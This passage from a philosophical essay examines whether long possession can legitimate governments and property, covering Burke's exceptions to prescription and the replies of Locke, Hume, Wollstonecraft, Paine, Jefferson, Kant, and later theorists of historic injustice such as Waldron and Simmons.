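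Burke also used the argument from time against the laws. Catholicism was the old religion of Ireland, and he wrote that the presumption, if not the right, "is ever on the side of possession". Catholics had received their faith from their ancestors, just as they had received the authority of the government. An old establishment that persecuted a new sect was at least consistent in demanding respect for the past, but a new one that persecuted an old religion was asking people to abandon their ancestors' beliefs on the word of rulers who had just abandoned their own.

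Burke thought the pope probably had little authority in Ireland before the English conquest. He said that English kings spent some four hundred years imposing that authority by force, then began using the same methods to remove it after the Reformation. This history complicates his argument, because the Catholic loyalty he defends as an old possession was partly the product of compulsion. He does not think this matters for people who now hold the belief sincerely, and in that respect he treats religion as he treats land.

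If a religion that began in force can become a possession, why couldn't the penal laws become one too? One of Burke's answers is that they had never achieved their purpose. After almost a century of persecution, he writes, Ireland was still "full of penalties and full of Papists". Another is that they had begun with a broken promise. When the Irish supporters of James II surrendered at Limerick in 1691, William III's commanders promised Catholics the religious freedom they had enjoyed under Charles II. The Irish Parliament never ratified this promise, but Burke argues that a king with the power to make peace binds the nation to its terms, since otherwise no rebel could safely surrender. Here he lets a bad beginning count against a government's acts several generations later, which he would not allow when someone challenged an old title to land.

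Burke returned to the subject in 1792, when Sir Hercules Langrishe, a member of the Irish Parliament, asked him whether Catholics should have the vote. They had lost it in 1728, so the exclusion had lasted 64 years, longer than the 60 years of possession that protected an English landowner against claims by the Crown. Langrishe thought that the Revolution of 1688 had made the state Protestant, so Catholics could enjoy everything under the state but could not be part of it.

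Burke, in *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland*, replies that letting people into a part of the state does not give them all of it. He accepts that some states can exclude most people from government. The nobles of Venice kept the highest offices but left others to ordinary citizens and generally stayed out of trade, so the people they excluded got something in return. Irish Catholics got nothing, and two million of them had to accept the rule of six or seven hundred thousand Protestants, many of whom were shopkeepers and servants like themselves. Burke predicts that a constitution with an elected house will either destroy such an exclusion or be destroyed by it.

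Burke's most interesting answer is that time normally makes a conquest acceptable by blending the conquerors with the conquered. In the letter printed in *The Works of the Right Honourable Edmund Burke*, he calls the events of 1688 in Ireland "not a revolution, but a conquest". That alone did not condemn them, since the Normans had conquered England just as harshly. But the Normans had gradually become English, and a Roman general could tell the Gauls that Gauls themselves commanded Roman armies and governed Roman provinces. Burke says time had blended the two peoples everywhere else, but the Irish laws kept them apart, so a hundred years had not made the conquest acceptable.

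Burke also reminded Irish Protestants that they had recently rejected an old arrangement themselves. Under a law of 1494, their parliament could pass only bills that the English king and his council had approved. In 1782 they demanded independence, and Britain gave up nearly three hundred years of precedents. They could hardly tell Catholics that everything settled in 1688 must last for ever. The Irish Parliament gave Catholics the vote in 1793.

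### The Jacobins as possessors of France

Lucas includes the Jacobins among Burke's exceptions because Burke denied that they were "*bonâ fide* possessors of the soil of France". The phrase comes from a 1793 paper on the war against France, in which Burke complained that Britain and its allies exchanged prisoners with the Jacobins on fair terms but did nothing when the Jacobins executed captured royalists who had fought on the allies' side. He said this treated the Jacobins as the rightful owners of France and the royalists as traitors. He was not laying down a rule about prescription, and he hardly needed one to deny a prescriptive title to a republic that was only about a year old.

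The paper suggests why more time might not have helped the Jacobins. The dispossessed owners were alive and still claimed their property. Burke thought that these owners, together with the clergy, the old law courts and the town corporations, were the true French nation, even if many of them had fled abroad. He saw the Jacobins as merely people who happened to be in the country and control it. He also said that they took property "without regard to prescription or possession", so they could not consistently appeal to prescription themselves.

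Another reason is that the French may have kept silent out of fear. Burke describes a country in which two people could not meet and talk without risking their liberty. He believed that at least twenty thousand people were in prison for crimes against the state, and that soldiers obeyed because the government would punish their families if they did not. In his account, Parisians needed a daily ticket from the authorities to buy bread, and the government could arrest a victorious general in his own camp without resistance. Much of this was war propaganda, but if it was true, the absence of resistance did not show that the French accepted their rulers.

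None of this proves that the Jacobins could never have gained a title. Lucas cites a modern scholar, Robert Hutchins, for the view that Burke thought the revolutionaries could not begin a new period of prescription. That view is stronger than anything in the 1793 paper, and it conflicts with Burke's statement that the latest prescription replaces all earlier ones. Exiles eventually die and frightened people may become content, so if a milder French republic had lasted two centuries, Burke's general doctrine would have given it a title.

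### Monopolies and the Church's forgotten claims

Burke's rejection of monopolies rests on older law. According to Lucas, Burke wrote in a letter that nobody could acquire a monopoly by prescription because it would be "contrary to common right". The seventeenth-century lawyer Edward Coke had said that a prescriptive claim must accord with common right. A right of way gained by prescription takes something from one landowner, who could have stopped it, but a monopoly takes the freedom to trade from everyone, including people not yet born. In a 1783 speech on India, Burke contrasted Magna Carta, which restrained power and broke monopolies, with the East India Company's charter, which created both.

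Burke also refused to let ministers defend wasteful spending by saying it was long established. Lucas mentions a 1772 debate on the navy's budget, in which Burke denied that the prime minister, Lord North, had any prescriptive right. Lucas also mentions Burke's later campaign to reduce the royal household.

On the Church bill of 1772, by contrast, Burke wanted time to count for more. Under the old maxim *nullum tempus occurrit regi*, no lapse of time could defeat a claim by the king. Parliament had limited this privilege in 1769, and the new bill would have similarly limited the Church of England's claims. Lucas reports that Burke conceded that nobody was then threatening landowners with old Church claims, as the Treasury had threatened the Duke of Portland, so the bill rested on principle rather than urgent need. He also conceded that prescription did not run against sacred property under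 existing law, so only a statute could protect the people who held it.

Burke still accepted the requirement of good faith at that time, so in his view a man who knew that his land belonged to the Church could not gain a right to it by holding it for years. Burke never applied this condition consistently to governments, though it might seem the simplest explanation of his other exceptions.

### Whether one rule covers the cases

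A requirement of good faith would explain why Burke refused to let time count for Hastings, who knew that the rules forbade presents, and for the Jacobins, but it does not explain his views on Ireland. Some supporters of the penal laws sincerely believed that they were leading Catholics to a better religion. Burke answered that every persecutor believes this, so sincerity could not justify a bad law. He also did not always require good faith for a title to be valid, since he defended Irish estates that he believed had begun in armed robbery without asking what the robbers or their heirs had believed.

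Continuity with an older order doesn't explain Burke's positions any better. It explains why he defended the dispossessed owners in France and the old religion in Ireland. But Britain's control of the Irish Parliament was almost three centuries old when he welcomed its end, and continuity can't distinguish a monopoly from an equally old monarchy. It also needs a rule for deciding which older order matters. In one letter to his son, Burke defended Irish Protestants' ownership of confiscated estates against the earlier Catholic owners, but attacked the political exclusion that had accompanied the confiscations.

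Benefit to the governed explains nearly all of these cases, including the newspapers' right to report debates. Burke tells Langrishe that the good of the commonwealth "is the rule which rides over the rest", though in a passage about religious toleration. But if benefit decides every case, a government's age seems to add nothing. A government would deserve obedience if, and only if, it benefited the governed, however new or old it was. Burke can reply that benefit is often uncertain, and that age should decide the uncertain cases but not those where the harm is plain.

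In the letter to Langrishe, Burke writes that even the poorest and least educated people can tell when the harm is plain. They are "judges of a practical oppression" because they feel it. He immediately adds that nobody should consult them about its causes or its cure. Their judgment can defeat the claim that a government benefits them, but it gives them no say in what replaces that government.

The idea of a law above all governments makes clearer what prescription can never do. Roman law let a man acquire another's field by holding it, but never let him acquire a free person as a slave that way. Burke's exceptions in India and Ireland have the same form. Long possession may settle who holds an office or an estate, but it cannot give the holder a right to oppress people. At Hastings's trial, Burke said, "In every patent of office the duty is included." A ruler who acquires an office through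 long possession therefore also acquires its duties. If he then declares that his subjects have no rights against him, Burke says, he has made war on them and is no longer their sovereign.

This rule explains how Burke could decline to examine the conquest of Bengal and still prosecute its governor, and how he could defend the Protestants' land but not their exclusive right to vote. It also explains his treatment of commercial monopolies. But the line between keeping an estate and continuing an oppression is less sharp than he needs. A family that lost its land in 1650 might still be poor because of it in 1790, and Burke would treat its claim to the land as closed.

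The rule does not fully explain Burke's position on France. He objected to what the Jacobins did, but he also denied that they were the right people to govern, and would presumably have denied it even if they had been gentle. That second objection depends on the ordinary conditions of prescription: enough time, no active rival, and subjects who are free to object. So his exceptions need at least two rules, one to limit what a ruler can gain through time and another to determine when time begins to count in the ruler's favour.

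### Whether Burke chose his exceptions by sympathy

Burke's exceptions often followed his political friendships. The Duke of Portland, whose land the Act of 1769 protected, belonged to Burke's party, while Lord North and the royal household, who got no help from prescription, were its opponents. Lucas thinks it understandable that many nineteenth-century readers saw Burke as a defender of expediency. He points to Burke's account of Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries, in which Burke treats the king's need for money as an excuse that revolutionary France did not have. This is damaging evidence, since a thief's need does not give him title to what he takes, although Burke also calls Henry a tyrant.

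Burke's two positions on Church property are more consistent than they look, because both protected the existing possessor. In 1772 he wanted to stop the English Church from recovering old land, and in 1790 he wanted to stop the French state from taking land the Church held.

Burke's work on India and Ireland is the best evidence against the charge. The people of Bengal had no votes to give him, and he spent years on the trial of Warren Hastings and lost. His support for Irish Catholics helped to lose him his seat in Parliament for Bristol in 1780. His mother was a Catholic, so he was not neutral, but he held much the same view of the penal laws in 1765 and in 1792, though his party's fortunes changed several times in between. He also protected the estates of Irish Protestants whose politics he detested. Personal sympathy may explain why he noticed some oppressions sooner than others, but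 it does not show that his reasons were bad, and other people can apply them to cases he ignored.

Burke's exceptions apply to a ruler who plunders his subjects, excludes most of them from the benefits of society or terrorises them into silence. They would not apply to many other usurpers, such as one who governs by settled laws, respects property, admits people of every religion to public office and allows his subjects to complain. Burke might call this usurper a criminal on the day he takes power, but the exceptions would not prevent his grandson from becoming the lawful ruler.

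## Critics who deny that time can turn a wrong into a right

Locke published his *Second Treatise* a century before Burke's *Reflections*. He would have denied that even the grandson of a usurper who ruled mildly had any right to the throne, unless the people had consented to the grandson's rule.

### Only free consent ends a usurpation

In his chapters on conquest and usurpation (Teaching American History, *Second Treatise Chapters 16-19*), Locke describes a robber who breaks into a man's house, holds a dagger to his throat and makes him seal a deed handing over his estate. Locke says the deed gives the robber no title, and an unjust conqueror's title is no better, because wearing a crown does not make the injury smaller. He adds that great robbers are rewarded with triumphs only because they are "too big for the weak hands of justice in this world".

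If the victim dies before he gets his estate back, Locke says, his son or grandson may keep suing until one of them recovers it. A conquered people has no court, so its only remedy is an appeal to Heaven, which means fighting and leaving God to judge. Its descendants may repeat the appeal until they have a legislature that the majority accepts. Locke's example is the Greeks, who he thought could justly throw off Ottoman rule as soon as they had the power, although the Ottomans had taken Constantinople more than two hundred years earlier.

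The same rule applies to a usurper who seizes a government from within and leaves its form unchanged. Neither he nor anyone who inherits from him has a title until the people are "at liberty to consent, and have actually consented". He therefore gains no title from a crowd that cheers in front of his soldiers, because it is not at liberty to refuse, or from a free people whose consent he has never asked for.

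Property lawyers would agree with part of this. New Advent's article on prescription gives the old maxim that time does not run against someone who is unable to act.

Locke holds that a government becomes rightful once its people freely accept it, however it began, so Hume's claim that almost every government began in force does not refute him. Hume would have to show that hardly any government has obtained free consent later either. That was probably true of the governments he knew, but it is less clearly true of modern democracies, because Locke accepts laws that people have freely agreed to through their representatives.

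Locke's broad notion of tacit consent creates a problem for his argument. If travelling on the highways were enough to show consent, the Greeks would have consented to the sultan's rule. He can avoid this by saying that tacit consent binds people only to a government that is already rightful. But then most subjects of an old usurpation have given no consent that counts, and their government is illegitimate on his theory however well it rules.

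Hume's better reply starts from property. If we trace any house or field back through its owners, he says, we will eventually find fraud and injustice. Locke's victim may hold his estate from an earlier robber, and if taking land by force voided every later title, nobody would own anything. Hume concludes that society cannot survive such an exact enquiry in private or public life. When subjects can say that their king's ancestors have governed for many ages, he says, their answer "admits of no reply".

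Locke could accept Hume's argument about houses and still reject it about kings. He says that everyone is born with a right to the freedom of his own person and a right to inherit his father's goods. A claim to inherited land depends on a chain of earlier owners, which may well include a thief, but a claim to freedom does not. A Greek born in 1690 was born with that right, whatever his ancestors had done to the people who lived there before them. Hume's argument is therefore a much better defense of old estates than of old dynasties. Locke also thought that the descendants of a conquered people kept their right to its land, and Hume's objection does weaken that claim. Jeremy Waldron, a modern legal philosopher, argues that changed circumstances can end such a right.

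In the *Reflections*, Burke imagines French peasants who refuse to pay rent to their lords. They quote a Mr. Camus, whose speech the National Assembly had published, as saying that "things ill begun cannot avail themselves of prescription". They argue that the lords' title began in force, and that peasants who made agreements with them in the days of slavery acted under duress, like the victim of Locke's robber. The Assembly had ignored the Church's long possession of its land but still wanted the peasants to pay, so Burke predicts that it will answer them with dragoons.

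This is a fair criticism of the Assembly, but a peasant could accept the conclusion and keep his money. Burke's peasants also rely partly on the argument from time themselves, since they say that the people who have cultivated the soil for generations have a truer pedigree than the lords with their parchments.

### Wrongs that people have only endured

Sir Brooke Boothby, a moderate critic whom Lucas quotes, told Burke in 1791 that "Wrong may be endured, but it cannot be established." Boothby accepted possession and prescription as good titles at first sight, but thought they must give way when someone produces a better right. He thus kept something like Burke's presumption that an old government is legitimate, but rejected the idea that time can make a bad title good.

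Another critic, Cooper, argued in 1792 that civil government could not be founded on having lasted a long time, because no government had lasted long when it first exercised power. Roman law had a similar maxim, that time cannot cure what was void from the beginning. Hume can answer Cooper easily, because he thinks people's need for order gives them a reason to obey even a new government.

Burke has more difficulty explaining why people should obey a government before its period of prescription is complete. The government can complete that period only if people obey it throughout. If they have a duty to do so, something other than prescription must create it. If they don't, the government gains its title through years of obedience it had no right to. Burke could accept this, since a squatter gains title to land in much the same way, by occupying it without a right to it. But he would then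 have to admit that people who resisted in the early years may have done nothing wrong, even if their grandchildren would be wrong to resist.

In *A Vindication of the Rights of Men* (1790), her reply to Burke's *Reflections*, Mary Wollstonecraft argued that time cannot affect some rights. She held that people receive these rights from God, as rational creatures, and not from their forefathers, so "prescription can never undermine natural rights". She gave the example of a father, who may squander the family's money without wronging his child but may not sell the child as a slave.

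She also asks how far back Burke wants to go. The House of Commons, whose age he admired, had grown powerful because Edward III needed money for his wars and Richard II was too weak to resist. In that period, she says, a man could settle a killing by paying a few marks but might be put to death for killing a deer. She quotes Hume's description of Edward's government as "only a barbarous monarchy". Burke could answer that the constitution owes its merit to four centuries of later adjustment, so the ignorance of the people who began it matters little.

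Some of her other examples count against that answer. The navy still seized working men and forced them to sea. Game animals kept by landlords ate poor farmers' crops, and the law punished any farmer who killed them. Centuries of adjustment had not removed these abuses, probably because the people who suffered from them had so little say in Parliament.

Wollstonecraft's most serious charge is that Burke's reverence for antiquity would protect the slave trade for ever. This is unfair to Burke, who wanted to end the trade and denied that time could give anyone a right to oppress. But to deny this, he had to agree with her that there are some rights prescription cannot override. They disagreed about which rights these were. Burke thought they included security against plunder and cruelty, while Wollstonecraft wanted everyone to have as much civil and religious liberty as is compatible with the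 same liberty for others.

In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), Wollstonecraft extended her argument against prescription to women. She called the appeal to prescription against natural rights one of the "absurd sophisms which daily insult common sense". Men had kept women out of government for longer than any dynasty had reigned, so if age alone gave a right to rule, men's claim would be among the strongest.

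### Whether the dead can bind the living

In 1689 Parliament submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary "for ever", and Burke quoted the words against people who thought the English could choose their kings. The foreword to *Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2* calls Paine's *Rights of Man* (1791) by far the most popular reply to Burke. Paine answered that no parliament could bind posterity, because one generation cannot own the next any more than one man can own another. He called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies.

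This answers the declaration of 1689 well, but prescription does not depend on that declaration. A dynasty that has ruled for a century can claim a right to rule because people have obeyed it all that time, whether or not their great-grandparents promised they would. Hume's account of allegiance does not depend on ancient promises either.

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter written in September 1789 while he was American minister in Paris, Jefferson draws the more radical conclusion that laws expire. He starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have a right to use it and take its produce without owning it. He argues that a man has no right to burden his land with debts that bind whoever holds it after him, because he could then use up its income for generations to come. He adds that a society has no right to do anything that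 no individual has a right to do.

To work out when a generation's power ends, Jefferson first imagines people who all come of age at 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. They could borrow for 34 years at first, but the limit would shrink each year until it was only one year. Since real generations overlap, he then uses the mortality tables of the French naturalist Buffon to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds up to 19 years. By then, most of the people who could have agreed to a law are gone. He concludes that laws and constitutions expire after 19 years, and that enforcing them for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

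Under Jefferson's scheme, a constitution's title expires rather than growing stronger with age, as Burke thinks it does. Jefferson compares people who have bought hereditary offices and privileges to honest buyers of something the seller had no right to sell. Roman prescription protected such buyers, but Jefferson thinks a nation owes them nothing, though it may compensate them out of generosity.

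Hume's essay on the contract contains an objection to this. If each human generation died before the next arrived, as happens with silkworms and butterflies, each could choose its own government. But people die and are born every hour, so no generation can start afresh. Hume thinks newcomers must mostly follow the established constitution if government is to be stable.

Jefferson's tables give him a date for laws to lapse even though generations overlap, but the date shows only when most of the original voters have died. It does not explain why their majority could bind someone who comes of age the day after the vote, who must live under the result for almost nineteen years without having had a say in it. A voter of 25 also sees the law lapse when he is 44, though he may still want it.

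In his reply of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison asks why a majority may bind anyone. He thinks its power comes from an agreement that everyone must have joined. People who come of age later have not expressly agreed to anything, so either they assent tacitly or the society must obtain express consent again whenever it gains members.

Madison's practical objections are stronger. The dead leave improvements as well as debts, and it is fair to charge people who enjoy the improvements. A nation may also borrow to repel a conquest that would have harmed its descendants. If property laws lapsed every nineteen years, land would lose value as the date approached and people would fight over what should replace the old rules. A constitution that kept expiring might also lose "those prejudices in its favor which antiquity inspires", and Madison thought such prejudices could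 help even the most rational government.

Paine favored a compromise in which old laws stay in force but each generation can repeal the ones it dislikes. He thought that people who could repeal a law and did not had consented to it. Jefferson rejected this compromise because bribery, factions and unequal representation can stop a majority from repealing a law it hates. Madison replied that the same obstacles could also stop a majority from renewing a law it needs.

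Hume's objection to tacit consent also counts against Madison. But Madison does not need tacit assent to show that letting laws expire automatically would do harm. That harm is a good reason to keep old laws in force until somebody changes them, but it does not help justify a government that prevents people from changing them.

### How many years make a usurper lawful

In 1791 an anonymous critic asked Burke how many generations it took to make a usurpation respectable, and whether "the tyrant Tippo" was yet the lawful sovereign of Mysore. Tipu Sultan was then at war with the British in southern India. His father, a military commander, had taken control of Mysore from its royal family about thirty years earlier, and that family still survived.

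Property law answers questions like this with exact periods, which vary widely. According to an old encyclopedia article at Catholic Answers, canon law required three years' possession for movable goods held under some apparent title, and thirty for goods without one. It required forty years for the Church's land and a hundred for claims against the Roman Church. When the article was written, Maine required forty years' possession of land and California five. Nothing about land makes forty the right number in one state and five in the other. Each legislature had to choose some period, and people could plan around it once they knew it.

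Prescription can be defended without naming the exact number of years a government needs to become legitimate. Nobody can name the day on which a child acquires an adult's judgment, yet children and adults differ, and the difference makes sense because judgment grows by degrees. A defender of prescription therefore has to say what grows as a government ages. Hume can say that people's scruples gradually fade. Burke can say, using his idea of presumption, that each crisis a constitution survives adds a little evidence in its favour. But his idea of prescription gives him no such answer, because if the years alone create the title, he cannot explain why a hundred should be enough and ten should not.

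A vague boundary also does not help when people most need a clear one. Suppose a usurper and his son have ruled for thirty years, an exiled prince lands with an army, and a colonel has to decide whose orders to follow. He cannot ask a court, and a rule that governments become lawful after roughly two or three generations does not tell him whom to obey. Hume admits the difficulty, calling many of the rules about property "uncertain, ambiguous, and arbitrary" and saying much the same of the rules about princes. He also cites the historian Rapin, who thought that only an appeal to heaven, meaning war, could settle the fourteenth-century dispute between Edward III and Philip of Valois. Locke had proposed the same remedy for conquered peoples.

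But a precise time limit would cause problems too. If everyone knew that a usurpation became lawful after sixty years, rivals would have a strong reason to attack in the fifty-ninth, much as Madison expected people to fight over property when Jefferson's nineteen years ran out. The usurper would also know exactly how long he had to keep his opponents quiet.

Another anonymous critic of 1791, whom Lucas quotes, objected to any rule that rewards a usurper for holding on to power. He thought neither wrongdoers nor their successors should profit from the wrong. Burke could reply that the successors are innocent and that punishing them would be cruel. That is a good reason not to imprison a usurper's grandson, but it does not explain why the grandson should go on ruling.

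### A doctrine that either side can use

Thomas Christie's warning that rights gained through the passage of time may be lost the same way applies to more than English liberties. If long possession creates political rights, it can create them for a tyrant as well as a parliament, and people on both sides of many disputes have relied on it. Duxbury (2016), in *Acquisitive prescription and fundamental rights*, describes how seventeenth-century parliamentarians used the idea against kings who abused their prerogative. In France, according to Lucas, those who claimed sovereignty by prescription were generally supporters of absolute monarchy.

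Lucas gives several later examples. In the 1760s the king's ministers pleaded prescription to defend general warrants, which let officials arrest people without naming them. An opposition editor soon reprinted an essay by George St Amand, who had written that "no prescription can be from illegal acts, or against liberty". On the eve of the French Revolution, commoners often demanded that lords should be able to lose their feudal dues by prescription. In 1796 the pamphleteer who had asked Burke for a statute of limitations, now writing about peace with France, concluded that time might make revolutions lawful. In the nineteenth century Unitarians, whom the established Church regarded as heretics, relied on prescription, while some Anglicans insisted that time could not legitimate an injury.

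This does not make the doctrine false. A rule that courts should believe reliable witnesses also helps whichever side has them. Burke's critics face the same problem when they deny that time counts, because an exiled king can
say that his claim never expires, just as a labourer without a vote can. Lucas notes that the phrase "natural right" appears in pamphlets written for the exiled Stuarts, including one of 1712 which argued that no prince should lose his natural right because of his religion.

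Burke had an answer to the fear that liberties would prove insecure. Inheritance, he wrote in the *Reflections*, "leaves acquisition free; but it secures what it acquires". People who have gained a liberty by long use can therefore hold it as firmly as the king holds his crown. Their hold is less secure once the king starts to take that liberty for himself. Prescription ordinarily requires peaceful possession, so people can protect their liberty to some extent by challenging each encroachment. Christie's warning is most serious for people who cannot make such challenges.

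Burke's quarrel with the Duke of Bedford exposed a different weakness in the doctrine. The duke and the Earl of Lauderdale had attacked Burke's pension from the Crown in the House of Lords. Burke replied in 1796 with *A Letter to a Noble Lord*, where he pointed out that Bedford's family owed its enormous estates to Henry VIII, who had given land taken from other people to a favourite. Burke did not want the estates confiscated, since he thought prescription had made them secure, but he warned the duke that revolutionaries like those in France would not respect it.

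Burke's critics took up the history and ignored the defence. William Miles described the letter as an attack on the nobility. The radical lecturer John Thelwall thought it dangerous to property as well, and asked whether Burke meant to shake "the foundations of all other inheritance" to make such usurpations more secure. Lucas says they misconstrued Burke's argument but understood his attitude, since Burke had told his son in 1793 that prescription was "the original ground of all known property". An owner who defends his land by prescription concedes that his ancestors may have stolen it, and he gains nothing from the concession if his readers reject prescription.

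### Kant's duty to obey without asking how power began

Immanuel Kant says in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797) that a people should not inquire into the origin of the supreme power with any practical aim. In his view, a historian may study how a dynasty seized the throne, but a subject may not conclude from the seizure that he need not obey.

Hume and Burke reach a similar conclusion about old governments, but Kant's reason has nothing to do with age. His argument runs roughly as follows:

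1. Without a common authority, each person follows his own judgment about what belongs to whom, so nobody's rights are secure, even if everyone means well.
2. People therefore have a duty to live under a common authority that makes and enforces law.
3. If subjects could resist whenever they thought that authority had begun badly, each would again be following his own judgment.
4. Nobody can judge between a people and its sovereign, because such a judge would himself be the sovereign.
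5. So subjects must obey the existing authority whatever its origin.

Kant condemned revolution, but he held that once one succeeds, people must obey the new government despite its unlawful beginning, and he set no waiting period. He also gave an institution's age no weight in judging what rulers should do. He thought they ought to reform old constitutions towards a republic and make only laws that a whole people could have agreed to. He thought no people could have agreed to a hereditary nobility, for example, so the state was entitled to let it die out.

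The threshold objection still has some force against Kant, because he has to say when a revolution has succeeded, and for a few weeks two governments may each control half the capital. But this period of doubt is much shorter than Burke's, which lasts for generations.

Kant's treatment of the old ruler is harder to defend. He allows that a deposed king keeps his right to try to recover the throne, because the rising against him was unjust. The king's former subjects must meanwhile obey the new government, so they could have a duty to fight him if it orders them to, even though he is within his rights. Hume and Burke can say that the king's claim weakens as the years pass, but Kant's argument gives no reason why it should.

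Kant also seems to require obedience to the worst governments in history. He makes an exception for immoral commands, which subjects should refuse to carry out. Some readers, such as Arthur Ripstein in *Force and Freedom* (2009), limit the duty further. They point out that Kant distinguished despotism, which still has laws, from barbarism, which has force without law or freedom. People under barbarism lack the common authority that his argument requires, so they have no duty to obey. On this reading, a regime of terror would gain nothing by lasting a century, but it could gain a claim to obedience fairly soon if it began to govern by law.

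## Whether changed circumstances, not time, do the work

Like Kant on Ripstein's reading, Jeremy Waldron thinks that lasting achieves nothing by itself. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (2004), he writes that he knows of no argument, even for prescription, that relies on the passage of time alone. The arguments rest on things that tend to happen over time, such as the settling of expectations and the loss of evidence about old titles. These changes would be enough even if they all happened in a week, and no length of time would be enough without them.

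### The last waterhole

Waldron first set out his theory in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992). He calls it supersession when an injustice no longer has to be reversed because circumstances have changed. In his example, several groups live on a large plain, each with its own waterhole. He tells the story in three versions.

1. Water is plentiful, so group G may keep group F away from its waterhole and tell F to use its own. Then every waterhole in the east dries up except G's. G may no longer keep F out, and probably has to draw up a rationing scheme.

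2. Water is plentiful again, but F's members descend on G's waterhole out of greed and force G to share it, while keeping their own to themselves. This is unjust and they ought to leave. Then the drought comes. F's members are now entitled to drink at the waterhole they invaded.

3. F could have survived the drought by moving to another waterhole further west, but from G's waterhole the journey is too long. F is stranded because of its own invasion. Some people will say that the invaders deserve no help, so Waldron asks about their infant children, many of whom would die on the way. The children have done nothing wrong and may drink.

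The principle that thirsty people may drink from the only water they can reach applies throughout, and only the facts change. Anyone who accepts the first version has admitted that a drought can alter what G may do with its own waterhole, and it would be odd if a drought could alter G's rights but could never change whether F is doing wrong. Waldron means that F's continued presence has stopped being a wrong, not merely that it is a wrong too burdensome to put right, although F may still owe G something for the original invasion.

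Waldron had in mind New Zealand, where the British Crown acquired 34 million acres, more than half the country, from the Ngai Tahu tribe for just over £14,750 and left the tribe 35,000 acres. An official tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably and repeatedly broken its treaty with the Maori. Waldron accepts that finding. But the population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, Maori and Europeans have intermarried extensively, and Britain would not take the settlers' descendants back. He therefore finds it unbelievable that justice still requires anything like the distribution of land it required then.

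The example shows who may use a resource much better than it shows who may govern. F's members may drink, but it does not follow that they may give G orders. G could run the rationing scheme, or the two groups could run it together. Paul Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that Waldron shows only that unjust distributions of property may become just in limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia was such a case.

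Waldron has argued separately that sovereignty can be superseded too. A modern state runs schools, hospitals and a welfare system, and he resists handing power back to an older form of government that could not run them. But if the ability to provide more services justifies keeping power now, it seems that it would also have justified the original conquest. The conquered people may also have had no say in which services a government ought to provide.

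### Lost farms and new lives

George Sher reached a related conclusion about compensation in "Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights" (1981). To compensate someone is to give him what he would have had if nobody had wronged him. Suppose a neighbour drove a family off its farm in 1850. Without that crime, the family's son might have built a mill there, and his great-granddaughter might now own a profitable business. But much of that business's value would have come from work the son never did. The family has also made its own choices since then, which partly explain why it is poor or rich today. Sher argues that with each generation, less of the difference between the family's actual position and its imagined one is due to the theft, so less of it calls for compensation.

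One might reply that the neighbour's heirs wronged each new generation by failing to pay the last one, and that some of those wrongs are recent. This means part of the debt is still owed, at least where somebody could have paid it. Sher's argument also has little force against a claim to political rights. A woman whose ancestors lost their country and who has no vote today can complain about her present position without working out what her life would have been like without the conquest.

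Anna Stilz also appeals to people's present lives in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), arguing that they may have a right to live in a particular place because their plans depend on it. A fisherman may have his work, his congregation and his children's school in one town, and he could not take them with him if a government expelled him. A person has this right only if he did not gain his place by wronging earlier occupants. A settler who takes a farm from an expelled family therefore does not acquire the right, but his daughter can, because she grows up there and had no part in the expulsion. The exiled family keeps its right to return after she is born, so for a while both may have good claims to live in the same district.

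In this theory, too, the right to live in a place is separate from the right to govern it. In her *Reply to My Critics* (2021), Stilz treats annexation differently from immigration because immigrants rarely threaten to impose alien rule on the people already there. The settler's daughter may stay in her home, but her right to stay does not give the army that brought her father a right to govern the town.

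Luoma and Moore (2024), in *Rectifying Historical Territorial Injustices*, prefer occupancy theories of this kind to theories based on historical title. They use the example of Mercia, an Anglo-Saxon kingdom that England absorbed long ago. Many English people must be descended from Mercians, but they do not think of themselves as a people or want a Mercian government, so no group remains that could take the territory back. Many Indigenous peoples, however, still have political institutions and want to use them. Their claims can therefore survive even when their dispossession is as old as Mercia's.

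### Rights that survive until their owner gives them up

Simmons, the philosophical anarchist, denies that a thief's circumstances can cancel his victim's rights. According to a review of his 2016 book *Boundaries of Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks a state's rightful boundaries must go back to land that its founders acquired justly. As David Miller explains in *Lockeans versus Nationalists on Territorial Rights*, Simmons thinks that a person who makes a thing part of his own projects owns it until he deliberately gives it up. Someone kept off his land by force has not given it up, so the wrong against him continues, as the Lateran Council would also have held.

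Simmons also thinks changed circumstances matter, but he thinks they can reduce a holding without ending the original right to it. He holds that everybody has a right to a fair share of the earth, so if needy newcomers arrive on an island, the first inhabitants may have to reduce their holdings to make room. At the waterhole, G would have to let F drink, but G would keep a share of that particular waterhole by its original right, as well as its complaint against the invaders. Waldron would instead have the two groups divide the water as if they were a new community.

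Miller asks why a person should have to use land to acquire it but not to keep it. He compares such a rule to the custom that whoever puts a towel on a sun lounger in the morning may keep it all day, even if he never lies on it. He also points out that the present occupiers are usually innocent. He thinks both they and the dispossessed have real claims, which have to be weighed against each other. In his view, the dispossessed may be owed compensation without being owed the whole territory.

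Simmons treats legal prescription as an administrative convenience with no moral basis. Miller thinks the law, from Rome onwards, more plausibly reflects a moral consensus about how to weigh an old owner's claim against a new one's. But the Romans refused prescription for land seized by violence. So if there was a consensus, it didn't favour conquerors, and Miller's argument works better for lapsed boundaries and honest mistakes than for invasions.

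Miller's stronger objection is that historical titles are nearly impossible to apply. Simmons concedes that nobody can trace enough of the history of land to settle actual territorial disputes. This is a serious weakness in a theory of who owns what, but it matters less to people still under alien rule, because they don't need an ancient deed to prove that they are.

### Rewarding people who hold out

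Waldron's theory seems to give wrongdoers a reason to hold on to what they have taken. He discusses this objection using the example of Israeli settlements in the territories Israel occupied in 1967. He thinks it undeniable that establishing them was unjust, and he observes that settlers hope, and their opponents fear, that the settlements will become legitimate in time.

His first answer is that supersession never gives anyone permission to commit an injustice. An unjust act should not take place, others should stop it if they can, and if it succeeds they should reverse it at once. The chance that its results might become just in eighty years is not "even the scintilla of a reason" for letting them stand now. If anything, it makes acting more urgent, because the victims can see that their claims may one day lapse.

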